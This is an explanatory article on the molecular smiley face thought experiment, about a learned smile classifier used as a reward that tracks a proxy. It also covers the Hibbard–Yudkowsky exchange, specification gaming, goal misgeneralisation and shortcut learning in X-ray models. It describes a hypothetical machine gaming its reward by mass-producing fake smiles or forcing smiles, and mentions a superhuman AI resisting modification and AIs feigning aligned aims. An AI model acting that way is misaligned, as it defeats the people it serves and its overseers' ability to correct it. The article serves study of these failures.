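# The Molecular Smiley Face Scenario: When a Learned Classifier Tracks a Proxy Instead of the Intended Concept

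## What is the molecular smiley face scenario?

The molecular smiley face scenario is a thought experiment in AI safety about a machine that takes its goals from a program trained to recognise smiling people. The program gives the right answer on every picture its makers show it, and the machine behaves well while its powers are modest. Once it can rearrange matter on a large scale, it fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, because the program also classifies those as smiles and they are much easier to produce in large numbers than happy people.

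Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the risks of machines smarter than humans, devised the scenario to criticise a plan by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard had suggested in 2001 that engineers could make very intelligent machines safe by training them to recognise human happiness and making that recognition the source of their motives. Nobody built such a machine, but the argument remains relevant, partly because developers now routinely train AI systems on scores from another learned program.

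### Classifiers, labels and rewards

A classifier, or recogniser, is a program that assigns inputs to categories or gives them a score for belonging to one. A smile recogniser takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers and returns "smile" or "not a smile", or a score between 0 and 1. Nobody knows how to write rules about pixels that pick out smiles reliably, so engineers use supervised learning. People label many photographs, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal settings until its outputs match the labels.

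The intended concept is the category the labellers had in mind. The algorithm receives only photographs and labels, so the rule it learns may rest on a proxy, a feature or category that agrees with the intended concept on the training examples but can differ from it elsewhere. For example, "mouth with upturned corners" would be a proxy for "smile". Conflict cases are inputs on which the two give different answers, such as a grimace of pain or a yellow badge with two dots and a curve on it. If the training photographs include no conflict cases, the proxy and the intended concept fit them equally well.

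A recogniser only sorts things. To make a machine act, engineers can use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. The system's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. The reward is easy to define for a chess program (one point for a win, for instance), but making people happy has no ready-made number. A recogniser can supply one if engineers point a camera at the people in a room, pass the pictures to the recogniser, and use its score as the reward. A learned scorer used this way is called a reward model. If a household robot tells a joke and somebody smiles, the score goes up and training makes joke-telling more likely. A more capable robot could also predict which action would lead to the highest score and choose that one.

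Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. In the robot, the recogniser's score serves as the motive, and predicting and telling jokes are means. Much of the dispute depends on this division, because improving the means does not by itself improve the recogniser.

### Hibbard's proposal

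*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) was a column in *Computer Graphics*, whose readers mostly cared about visualisation. Hibbard expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and much more intelligent ones soon after, since the machines would help with their own engineering. He asked how people could live safely alongside them.

Hibbard began by rejecting the best-known answer, the three laws that the novelist Isaac Asimov invented for fictional robots in 1942. They told robots not to harm humans, to obey them, and to protect themselves where that conflicted with neither. Hibbard wrote that laws are ambiguous and that applying them takes judgement, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to start from biology, where animals learn through values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others. In humans those values are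 emotions, so he proposed that engineers give machines emotions instead of laws, the main one being unconditional love for all humans.

Engineers would first build relatively simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in facial expressions, voices and body language. They would then "hard-wire" the result into more complex machines as innate emotional values, so that human happiness reinforced those machines' behaviour and human unhappiness discouraged it. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict the prices of securities, and these predictions would also serve as values. Hibbard was willing to add measures of quality of life such as health and wealth.

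He thought the behaviour of a machine that maximised average happiness might be reinforced when unhappy people died, so he asked for something closer to the love of a mother, who values each child and puts her energy where a child needs it. A machine built to want human company might force itself on people who would rather be alone, so it should value company only when people wanted it. He also thought machines should have no values in their own interest. He expected that voters, once they understood the issue, would support regulations requiring all this, as they support safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

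These cautions all concern what a machine should do with a measurement of human happiness. The column does not warn that the simple machines might learn to recognise something that merely went along with happiness in the examples, rather than happiness itself, and Yudkowsky criticised this omission.

Retellings tend to simplify the proposal. *Happiness maximizer*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, mentions only pictures of people with smiling faces. The proposed recogniser also uses sound and movement, which makes it somewhat harder to fool than one that uses only photographs. But it is still a rule fitted to examples, and it too may have conflict cases that nobody has shown it.

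### Yudkowsky's reply

The criticism took some years to reach its familiar form. In May 2003 Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that tiny mannequins would satisfy a recogniser of the kind Hibbard wanted. Hibbard (2003) preserved the message in his reply the next day, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (SIAI was Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence). The smiley faces appeared a year later, in a one-sentence example in Yudkowsky (2004), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. That same year, Hibbard revised his plan so that machines would keep learning to recognise happiness instead of having the ability fixed. In early June 2006 Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, posted a book chapter for comment that used the 2001 column as its example of a technical failure. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) published the chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* as "Artificial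 Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". Yudkowsky (2011) cited the column again in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. In September 2012 Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, admitted an error in the plan, but not the one Yudkowsky had alleged.

In the main text, a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky discusses how to create a powerful AI that pursues a chosen aim. He sorts failed attempts into two categories, which he describes as informal and fuzzy.

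A philosophical failure is an attempt to build the wrong thing, so that even success would help nobody. Yudkowsky's example is a programmer who builds a favourite political system, communism, into a machine. Communism's first supporters were mostly idealists who expected it to make people happier and shorten their working hours. That was a factual prediction, and it was wrong. A capable machine could correct its makers' factual mistakes. One built before Copernicus, for example, could have learned that the Earth goes round the Sun. But if the programmer writes in the political system itself, rather than the benefits it was meant to bring, the machine has no grounds for revisiting the choice when the system turns out badly.

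A technical failure occurs when code runs exactly as its programmers wrote it but does not do what they think it does. In discussing this kind of failure, Yudkowsky quotes Hibbard's passage on recognisers and retells an old, possibly apocryphal story about an army neural network that learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones when its makers thought it was detecting tanks. He then imagines a network trained to separate smiling human faces from frowning ones. He asks which group it would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in, and whether a superintelligence with this network hard-wired as its source of goals would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

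Hibbard (2006) thought this unfair and objected in *Two draft papers*, among other things, that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation of the idea. Yudkowsky (2006) replied in the same thread that he had picked on Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote named people. Most others who had made similar suggestions had done so in conversation or quick emails, which he did not think it right to hold against them. He also put the charge more strongly than in the chapter, where he asks whether the galaxy would end up tiled, and wrote that he was arguing that the proposal destroys the world.

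Yudkowsky (2012), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, reused the chapter's material in another collection, where the philosopher Colin Allen added a commentary. Allen found nothing wrong with the two categories as rules of thumb but compared them to the stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high, which is correct but too general to act on. That seems fair if the categories are supposed to guide engineers. They are more useful for working out what kind of mistake the smiley faces illustrate, which is less obvious than it looks.

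### The scenario in five steps

Yudkowsky did not number the steps, but the same sequence runs through the chapter and, in its most compact form, through a paragraph in Yudkowsky (2015), *The Value Loading Problem*:

1. The makers fit a recogniser to examples that people have labelled.
2. The recogniser learns a boundary between "smile" and "not a smile" that agrees with the labels, and that may differ from the intended boundary elsewhere.
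3. The makers fix the recogniser as the machine's reward.
4. At first the machine is too weak to produce odd inputs, so nobody sees the recogniser misjudge one and nobody corrects it.
5. Later the machine can produce them, and it makes whatever scores highest most cheaply.

Recognisers are routinely trained to classify their example photographs correctly. But many different rules fit any given set of labelled photographs, so the labels alone cannot single out the rule the labellers had in mind. A recogniser that gets the examples right may therefore have learned either a good rule or a bad one.

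If the reward cannot change, any misjudgement in it will last. In the 2006 exchange, Hibbard explained that by "hard-wire" he had meant "static", and said that he no longer held that part of the plan (*Two draft papers*, 2006). People might be able to correct the mistakes of a recogniser that kept learning from them. Yudkowsky doubted that this would help for long. He argued in his email of 6 June that once the machine is a superintelligence, a vast number of tiny faces, each scoring as a smile, outweighs people's frowns. The chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic adds that humans are very unlikely to be able to modify a machine of superhuman intelligence without its consent.

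The scenario involves more than a bad classifier, because the machine's early weakness hides the flaw. While the machine is weak, it can produce something the recogniser accepts only by doing what people ask and so making them smile. A machine that seeks real smiles therefore behaves just like one that seeks anything with upturned corners. The makers see it working and conclude that the method is sound, and further testing of the same sort only seems to confirm this. Yudkowsky describes a "huge context change" between this developmental stage, when the programmers are cleverer than the machine and can rewrite its code, and everything that comes afterwards.

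Programmers could deal with molecular smiley faces before the machine is able to build one, by drawing one, showing it to the recogniser and labelling it "not a smile". But in *Magical Categories*, an essay that returns to his dispute with Hibbard, Yudkowsky answers in effect that people have not imagined most of the borderline cases a very capable machine could bring about, and would disagree about how to label many of them. On that view, the smiley face stands for any conflict case the makers failed to think of. How well labelling examples in advance would work depends on how many such cases there are and how well a recogniser extends its corrections from one to the next, which are questions for experiment.

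In the last step, Yudkowsky supposes that the machine has nanotechnology, meaning machinery that assembles objects molecule by molecule. The machine makes molecular faces because a picture of a smile needs only a small number of molecules, while a smiling human needs a body, food and some years of growing up. If every recognised smile adds to the reward, pictures are by far the better use of a galaxy's worth of matter. The chapter does not spell out that assumption. If the reward were capped at the level that one contented household produces, the machine would gain nothing directly by covering the galaxy, although propping a picture in front of the camera might still be an easier way to earn that reward than keeping a household contented. Hibbard had warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, but he gave no formula in its place, so the column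 leaves open whether the reward is capped.

Allen also complained that Yudkowsky asks his readers to "flash forward" to a time when the machine is superhumanly intelligent but offers no clue how this leap occurs. The catastrophe depends on the leap, but the same mechanism could cause a smaller failure in a machine of ordinary abilities if it found an input that it could produce and that the recogniser wrongly accepted.

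### Tiny faces and forced smiles

People often confuse two stories when they retell the scenario. In one, the machine makes tiny faces and the recogniser wrongly counts them as smiles. In the other, the machine makes living people smile by means they would hate, and the recogniser correctly counts the smiles.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky separates the problem of learning the wrong concept from the problem of pursuing the wrong goal. After arguing that a recogniser may well accept molecular faces, he supposes that Hibbard gave the machine a concept covering exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. The machine would again seem to work at first, while pleasing its programmers was its only way of generating smiles. Later it would rip off people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and start making copies. Yudkowsky had described both problems in his 2003 message, which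 said that a machine rewarded for happiness in faces, voices and body language could be satisfied by "euphoride", an imaginary drug that gives real people happy expressions, and also by quintillions of micromachined mannequins that only imitate them.

Better examples and a better recogniser reduce the trouble with fakes, and a perfect recogniser would end it. None of these would prevent forced smiles, because there the recogniser has made no mistake. In the terms of the 2008 chapter, the tiny faces are a technical failure, as Yudkowsky says, but the forced smiles look much more like a philosophical one. The makers asked for a sign of happiness and got it, but it was the wrong thing to want. Hibbard's own worry about the deaths of unhappy people is the same kind of problem, because the machine could be right about the happiness of every survivor.

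Whether the recogniser is right to accept an example depends on which concept its makers had in mind. If they meant "smiling face", a face wired into position arguably qualifies. If they meant "happy person", as Hibbard surely did, the wired face is a fake that a good enough recogniser would reject. The drug is a harder case, because the person who takes it may really feel happy. Using it would be close to the error that Hibbard conceded in 2012, when he wrote that the machine would modify humans to satisfy them more easily.

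### Specification gaming, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

AI researchers have since developed terms for this kind of failure. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective while failing to do what its designers wanted. It is usually called reward hacking when the objective is a reward in reinforcement learning, though many writers use the two terms interchangeably. Both terms describe the last of the five steps, in which the machine makes whatever scores highest.

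In the simplest cases of specification gaming, a person wrote the objective by hand. For example, a programmer might reward a cleaning robot for each piece of litter it picks up, and the robot might learn to tip over the bin and start again. The programmer can reread the rule and see the loophole. In the smiley face scenario, learning produced the objective, which exists only as a large collection of numerical settings inside the recogniser, so nobody can find the loophole by reading it. The cleaning rule was also the rule the programmer meant to write, even though it expressed the programmer's goal poorly, whereas a learned recogniser can fail to match even the rule its makers meant to give it.

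Goal misgeneralisation is a different fault, in which a trained system pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. It can happen even when the reward is correct. Suppose the smile recogniser is perfect, and the robot trains in a home where people smile mostly at dinner. Its policy may amount to "get everyone to the dinner table". In another household, where people quarrel at dinner, the robot still brings them to the table, and they scowl. The recogniser correctly gives this a low score. In practice, a system that games its specification keeps earning a high score, while a system whose goal has misgeneralised may earn a very low one and keep behaving the same way.

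Yudkowsky's versions of the scenario fall on both sides of this line. In the 2008 version, the recogniser is hard-wired and the machine pursues its score, so the result is specification gaming with a learned objective. The recogniser's boundary generalises badly, which resembles goal misgeneralisation, but the bad generalisation is in the reward, not the policy. In the 2004 version, an AI trained on the problem of making humans smile "may acquire a utility function" (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that a solar system full of tiny smiley faces would satisfy. This version has no recogniser. The goal forms inside the machine during training, which is goal misgeneralisation as researchers now use the term. Examining the recogniser thoroughly might therefore prevent the 2008 disaster but would not protect against the 2004 one.

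## Why do labelled examples leave open which concept is learned?

The scenario relies on the claim that labels alone cannot single out one rule. Yudkowsky supported this with a counting argument in *Magical Categories* (2008).

### Counting the possible concepts

A black-and-white picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels. Each pixel is either black or white, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures, a number with 19,729 digits. Sorting pictures into smiles and everything else means giving each possible picture a yes or a no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them. The LessWrong entry *superexponential conceptspace* gives the general rule that n yes-or-no properties allow 2^n descriptions and 2^(2^n) concepts.

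Suppose faces differ only in whether the mouth turns up, whether the face is human, and whether it is life-size or tiny. That gives eight kinds of face and 2^8 = 256 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. The makers have photographs only of life-size human faces, so their labels cover two of the eight kinds. The other six are unlabelled, so 2^6 = 64 of the sortings fit every label. Of these, 32 count a tiny, non-human face with an upturned mouth as a smile and 32 do not. The same even split holds for any kind of face missing from the training photographs, and more photographs of life-size humans would not change it.

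A learner with no preference among the rules that fit its labelled examples would learn nothing about new pictures, and would need a label for every possible picture. Any useful learner must therefore have an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the examples equally well. For instance, it might prefer rules that depend on few features. Yudkowsky concluded that supervised learning is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias". This is hard to dispute mathematically, but it leaves open which rules real learners favour.

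### Two sortings that fit the same labels

Yudkowsky then describes two small sets of pictures. The machine trains on the first, which has 11 labelled pictures. After becoming superintelligent, it encounters the second, which has 11 unlabelled pictures, including galaxies, nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces.

| Pictures | Label in training | Sorting the makers want | Rival sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
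| 3 smiles | smile | smile | smile |
| 4 frowns, 2 cats, a boat, a car | not a smile | not a smile | not a smile |
| 1 new smile | none | smile | smile |
| 2 molecular smiley faces | none | not a smile | smile |
| 2 new frowns, 2 new cats, 2 galaxies, 2 nanofactories | none | not a smile | not a smile |

Both sortings agree with all 11 labels, as do the other 2,046 ways of sorting the second collection, most of them silly. Yudkowsky concludes that the sorting the machine adopts depends on how it generalises from examples, and that the correct sorting depends on what its makers want, so the pictures alone determine neither.

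Labelled examples can still rule out some concepts. In an earlier version of the example, which Hibbard quoted in an email of 15 June 2006, the pictures labelled "not a smile" showed only dogs, cats, boats and a car. The rule "contains a human face" would have fitted those labels perfectly. The frowns in the 2008 version exclude that rule, because a frowning person has a human face but isn't smiling. A molecular smiley face labelled "not a smile" would likewise exclude the rival concept that counts such faces as smiles, but someone would have to think of including one.

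Hibbard had complained that Yudkowsky was assuming a machine too crude to make distinctions that are trivial for people. Yudkowsky replied that telling two pictures apart is trivial, since a program can just check whether their pixels match. Deciding which of them belongs with the smiles is a different task. No pixel marks a picture as a positive example, and a machine could register every difference between a molecular face and a human one and still put both in the same group. In the 2006 email Hibbard accepted part of this. He had asked for a machine that recognises emotions as accurately as any human, and he agreed that it was better to ask for one that classifies as humans do.

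### What a held-out test guarantees

Engineers keep some labelled examples out of training, then test the recogniser on them to check whether it has learned the right rule. Yudkowsky uses the army tank story to show how this check can go wrong.

In his telling, researchers took 200 photographs, 100 of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of forest with no tanks. They trained a neural network on half of each group until it classified all of those correctly. It also classified the other 100 photographs correctly. The Pentagon then ran its own tests and found that the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy weather from sunny weather.

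The researchers' test was sensible. If a recogniser gives the wrong answer on a fraction e of the pictures from some source, the chance that it makes no mistakes on 100 fresh pictures drawn independently from that source is (1 − e)^100. When e is 3%, this is 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. An error-free run on 100 pictures therefore puts the true error rate on that source below about 3% at 95% confidence. It cannot rule out an error rate of 1%, because a recogniser that is wrong that often would still pass more than a third of the time. An error-free run on 10,000 pictures would lower the limit to about 0.03%.

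This guarantee holds whichever rule the recogniser learned and however many other rules would have fitted the training labels. So we can know that a recogniser works on pictures from the same source even though the number of possible concepts is enormous.

The guarantee does not hold for other pictures. Yudkowsky is correct that even the slightest difference in context removes it, but small differences often do less harm than this suggests. If 99% of the pictures in use come from the old source and 1% are of some new kind, the error rate can rise by at most one percentage point, even if the recogniser gets every new picture wrong. That limit does not apply to a slight change that affects every picture, such as a new camera.

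A recogniser that has learned a proxy gives the wrong answer on every conflict case and no other input, so its error rate equals the share of conflict cases among its inputs. In the tank example, where "cloudy" was the proxy for "tank", the conflict cases are tanks in sunshine and empty forest under cloud. The researchers' 200 photographs contained none, so the network made no errors on the training half or the held-out half. If the weather in the Pentagon's photographs had nothing to do with the tanks, about half of those photographs would have been conflict cases, and the network would have done no better than chance.

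The same reasoning applies to a smile recogniser that accepts anything with upturned corners. If the training photographs contain no drawings or models of smiles, its error on them is zero. If 1% of its inputs in use are smiles on posters or badges, its error is 1%, which most engineers would think excellent. Now suppose a machine rewarded by this recogniser makes a trillion molecular smiley faces in a world with eight billion smiling people. More than 99% of the faces are then conflict cases, so the recogniser is wrong about nearly all of them, although its rule has not changed.

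Held-out testing relies on the supply of inputs staying the same. When a machine is rewarded according to the recogniser's score, its actions help determine that supply, so the rate of conflict cases measured beforehand may be a poor guide to the later rate.

### Did the tank story happen?

Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected several decades of retellings of the tank story and concluded that it probably never happened. The versions disagree on almost every detail, including whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, whether the photographs were taken from the ground, the air or a satellite, and whether the network learned to detect cloud, shadow, the time of day or how the film was developed. None can be traced to a first-hand report. The story was already circulating when the AI critics Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published it in 1992 and called it a legend.

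Branwen did find a plausible origin for the story. In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and a colleague, N. C. Randall, worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs for the US Army. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The programme removed overall brightness from its pictures, so it was unlikely to have made the mistake in the story. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky by email that he had attended a talk on tank detection in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, and had suggested there that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed that suggestion, and Branwen guesses that it came to be treated as fact as people repeated it. The link between the talk Fredkin attended and Kanal's project is also an inference, though a reasonable one.

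Similar mistakes happen in practice. Branwen quotes Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, on a project to recognise 54 classes of insect. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and bubbles formed in different patterns on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but when the researchers checked which parts of the pictures affected its answers, they found that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

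Branwen nevertheless thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger, and cites a study by Torralba and Efros (2011) that tested recognisers on photo collections they had not been trained on. A car recogniser's accuracy fell substantially, from 57% to 36%, but it was still far from useless. Even without the statistical guarantee, a recogniser often doesn't fail completely in ordinary use. Branwen also points out that a system that keeps learning will turn its mistakes into new training examples. Hibbard's hard-wired recogniser could not have done this.

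### Distinctions that leave no trace

A more careful photographer could have prevented the problem in the tank story by photographing tanks in all kinds of weather. Yudkowsky thinks some gaps in training data are harder to fill, because the labellers' reasons for drawing a boundary may never have affected any label.

He describes the intended concept as casting a shadow on the training data. The labellers' concept has many parts, and each photograph involves only some of them. Suppose two people label the same photographs of human faces. One would count a tiny, realistic sculpture of a smiling face as a smile and the other would not, but they agree about everything in the photographs. Their labels are therefore identical, and no learner could work out from the labels alone which person had made them.

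Yudkowsky uses the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought for years in court over whether to stop the treatment keeping her alive. He imagines training a machine on pictures of people from ancient Greece, labelled living or dead, and then asking it whether ending her treatment would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was in her condition, so the considerations people raised about her case played no part in labelling the pictures. The machine could not learn them from the labels, and the people who made the labels might never have thought about them.

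Yudkowsky calls a category "unnatural" when its boundary depends sensitively on the values of the people drawing it. He thinks people immediately reject a molecular smiley face because they don't want the galaxy filled with such things. Someone sorting artworks into smiling and frowning would put the Mona Lisa with the smiles, although she is only paint. On this view, people consult their wishes without noticing, so it feels obvious to them that a molecular face is not a smile, and they underestimate how much a learner would have to know to agree with them.

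In the 2006 email Hibbard answered that people agree on classifications well enough to understand one another, and that everyone agrees a molecular smiley face is not a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with their classifications. He is surely right about the consensus. But his reply relies on information about what people would say about a new case, which implies that the labelled photographs alone are not enough. A machine that has learned a great deal about people from other sources might also guess correctly, and this possibility is central to the later dispute over machine understanding.

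### Does the count show that learners will go wrong?

Even if almost all the rules that fit the labels are bad, it doesn't follow that the learned rule will be bad. Belrose and Pope (2024) showed this with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were responding to a different argument by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who had suggested that training might produce AIs that only pretend to share their makers' aims, partly because so many different aims would lead to such pretence. Belrose and Pope observed that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise.

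Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to assign answers to pairs has more than 430 million digits. The network trained on only 992 problems. Nearly all the assignments that get those 992 right get almost all the other problems wrong, so one chosen at random would almost certainly fail. But trained networks do generalise to addition problems that were not in their training data.

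Neural networks can represent rules that fit their training examples but fail on new ones. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on others. These networks were nearly perfect in training but scored under 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Their internal settings were often close to those of a network that had trained in the ordinary way and scored 98.5%, so ordinary training avoided bad rules that were nearby.

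Belrose and Pope say the parody's mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one. The answer then depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Training is also not a random draw.

This is a sound objection to treating the size of 2^(2^65,536) as evidence that a smile recogniser will accept molecular faces. Yudkowsky's essay makes a slightly different argument, that the learner's inductive bias determines which concept is learned and "may not match what the user has in mind". Belrose and Pope's examples support the claim that inductive bias determines the result, but they make the possible mismatch less alarming. A bias that leads from 992 sums to addition in general is evidently a good one for arithmetic, and it is probably no accident that people build learners whose biases suit the tasks people care about.

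In the molecular smiley face scenario, two fairly simple rules both work well on ordinary photographs but classify molecular smiley faces differently. Success at addition gives little guidance about which rule a network would learn, because new addition problems resemble the training problems and contain no rival rule that people would find tempting. Finding out takes experiments in which two features fit the labels equally well, and researchers have run many of these.

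Belrose and Pope also discuss an old puzzle about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, but it also snaps at any small black dot, and where nearly all the dots are flies, the two descriptions fit its behaviour equally well. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem and thought natural selection could not settle which of the two the frog is after. Belrose and Pope answer that there need be no precise fact of the matter, and that training only has to produce good behaviour in situations a system is likely to encounter. That seems right for the frog, which does not make black dots. But the machine in Yudkowsky's scenario eventually makes molecular smiley faces, so the situations it is then likely to encounter depend on which concept it learned, the question Belrose and Pope set aside.

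They do not claim that a learned classifier can be trusted no matter how hard a system searches for high scores. In one of their examples, a hospital planner generates a huge number of possible plans for an operation and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. They expect it to choose something like telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They think this falls well short of scheming, the behaviour they are concerned with, but it is a small version of the smiley face problem.

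### Are human concepts natural?

The most hopeful answer to Yudkowsky is that the structure of the world limits which concepts a learner is likely to learn. If good learners of every kind tend to find the same categories, a few labels may be enough to indicate one of them.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides it into three claims. The first is that for most physical systems, a short summary captures everything about the system that affects things far away from it. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. The third is that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones. A gear, for example, consists of a vast number of vibrating atoms, but its angle of rotation is all anyone needs to predict what the rest of the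 gearbox will do. If all three claims are true, a machine would probably come to have concepts much like ours without anyone specifying them pixel by pixel.

The way babies learn words gives the idea some support. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, far too few to choose among all possible categories. Most of the narrowing down must therefore happen before a baby hears the word.

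Their paper also proves when one mind's concept must be available to another. Two observers, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observable things, X1 and X2, but explain them with different hidden variables. Once the value of either hidden variable is known, X1 must give no further information about X2. Alice wants to be sure that her variable can be calculated from Bob's, whichever variable he uses.

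Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure Bob's variable determines hers exactly when X1 and X2 each determine her variable on their own. If they do, her variable is information that X1 and X2 share, and Bob's variable contains everything they share. Conversely, Bob could choose X1 or X2 itself as his hidden variable, so a variable that can be calculated from any choice he makes must be determined by each of them alone. Their example is temperature. Two separate portions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, which can be calculated from either portion, and given that temperature, the molecules in one portion are independent of those in the other. The result still holds under small departures from these conditions, but many systems have no suitable variable.

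Smiles might meet these conditions reasonably well, since you can usually tell from one half of a mouth whether the other half is smiling. But the same is true of a drawn smiley face. A learner that found only natural categories could still have several to choose from, such as "smiling human", "smile shape" and "happy person", and all three could fit the labels on a set of honest photographs. The hypothesis would then reduce an enormous number of candidates to a handful, but would not settle the choice that matters to Hibbard.

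Yudkowsky would reply that "smile", as Hibbard needs it, is not a natural category. It has to exclude the molecular faces, the wired faces and whatever else people would be horrified to see a machine produce, and these have nothing in common except that human values rule them out. This argument is less convincing for the molecular faces than for the drugged person with a happy expression. A few thousand molecules arranged in a curve differ from a living person in almost every respect, so a learner that had formed the category "living person" would easily exclude them. The drugged person would still be hard to classify. Molecular smiley faces may therefore be one of the easier conflict cases.

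The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a related claim, that neural networks come to represent things in similar ways as they grow. Huh and colleagues (2024), who named it, reported that it held even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent agreement came from the way researchers measured it. Larger networks describe each input with more numbers, which can raise similarity scores even for unrelated networks. They also have more layers, so researchers who report the best match among all pairs of layers will find a better one by chance. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that one network's response to a picture was paired with the other's response to an unrelated item, and counted only the similarity above what these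 shuffled pairs produced.

After this correction, the growing agreement in overall structure largely disappeared. Networks still tended to agree on which inputs are most alike, but not on how far apart they are. That remains encouraging for Wentworth, because a category depends more on which inputs are alike than on the exact distances between them.

The finding is not settled. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for the choice of the best pair of layers can remove the trend, so they regard convergence in overall structure as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures of neighbours and of overall structure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. Another critique, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), raises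 the disjunction problem again, because two networks may agree only because both rely on the same spurious correlation. For example, two smile recognisers would agree if both responded to upturned mouth corners.

Evidence about people bears more directly on whether machines' concepts match ours. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports that brain activity in native speakers of three languages lines up along shared conceptual features, and that language models also encode meaning partly independently of the language used. The paper suggests that people may converge because they learn in a shared world, where families, for example, have a similar structure in many cultures.

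If that is the reason, the agreement may not extend to things that neither people nor machines have encountered. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) offers a weaker alternative to Wentworth's view, comparing shared concepts to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under similar pressures. On this account, convergence can be real and useful but still break down when the architecture or the training pressure changes. No person or machine has developed a concept of a smile in a world where molecular smiley faces were common.

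## Which features do neural networks pick up when several fit the labels?

Researchers have repeatedly found image classifiers that rely on something other than what the labellers had in mind. This is usually called shortcut learning. A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended concept. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) advises against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would be enough to explain its score.

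The best-documented cases date from 2018 to 2021 and involve networks far weaker than today's, so they provide little evidence of what current systems can do. They are still useful because the researchers knew much about what was in the pictures, and in most cases nobody was trying to fool the network.

### Chest X-rays and hospital markings

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The study's 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a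 perfect network has an AUC of 1.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It also did worse on each of its own hospitals separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. This is because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a network that can identify where an X-ray came from will do well on the mixture without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues ranked the X-rays by hospital alone and got an AUC of 0.861.

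A second network, trained only to tell the hospitals apart, correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. It responded strongly to a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Most other parts of the picture also revealed the hospital, so covering the token would probably not have helped much.

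This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the information, so Zech and colleagues tested that. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of the total, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but in all four sets with unequal rates, the network scored higher on X-rays from the two hospitals and lower on those from Indiana.

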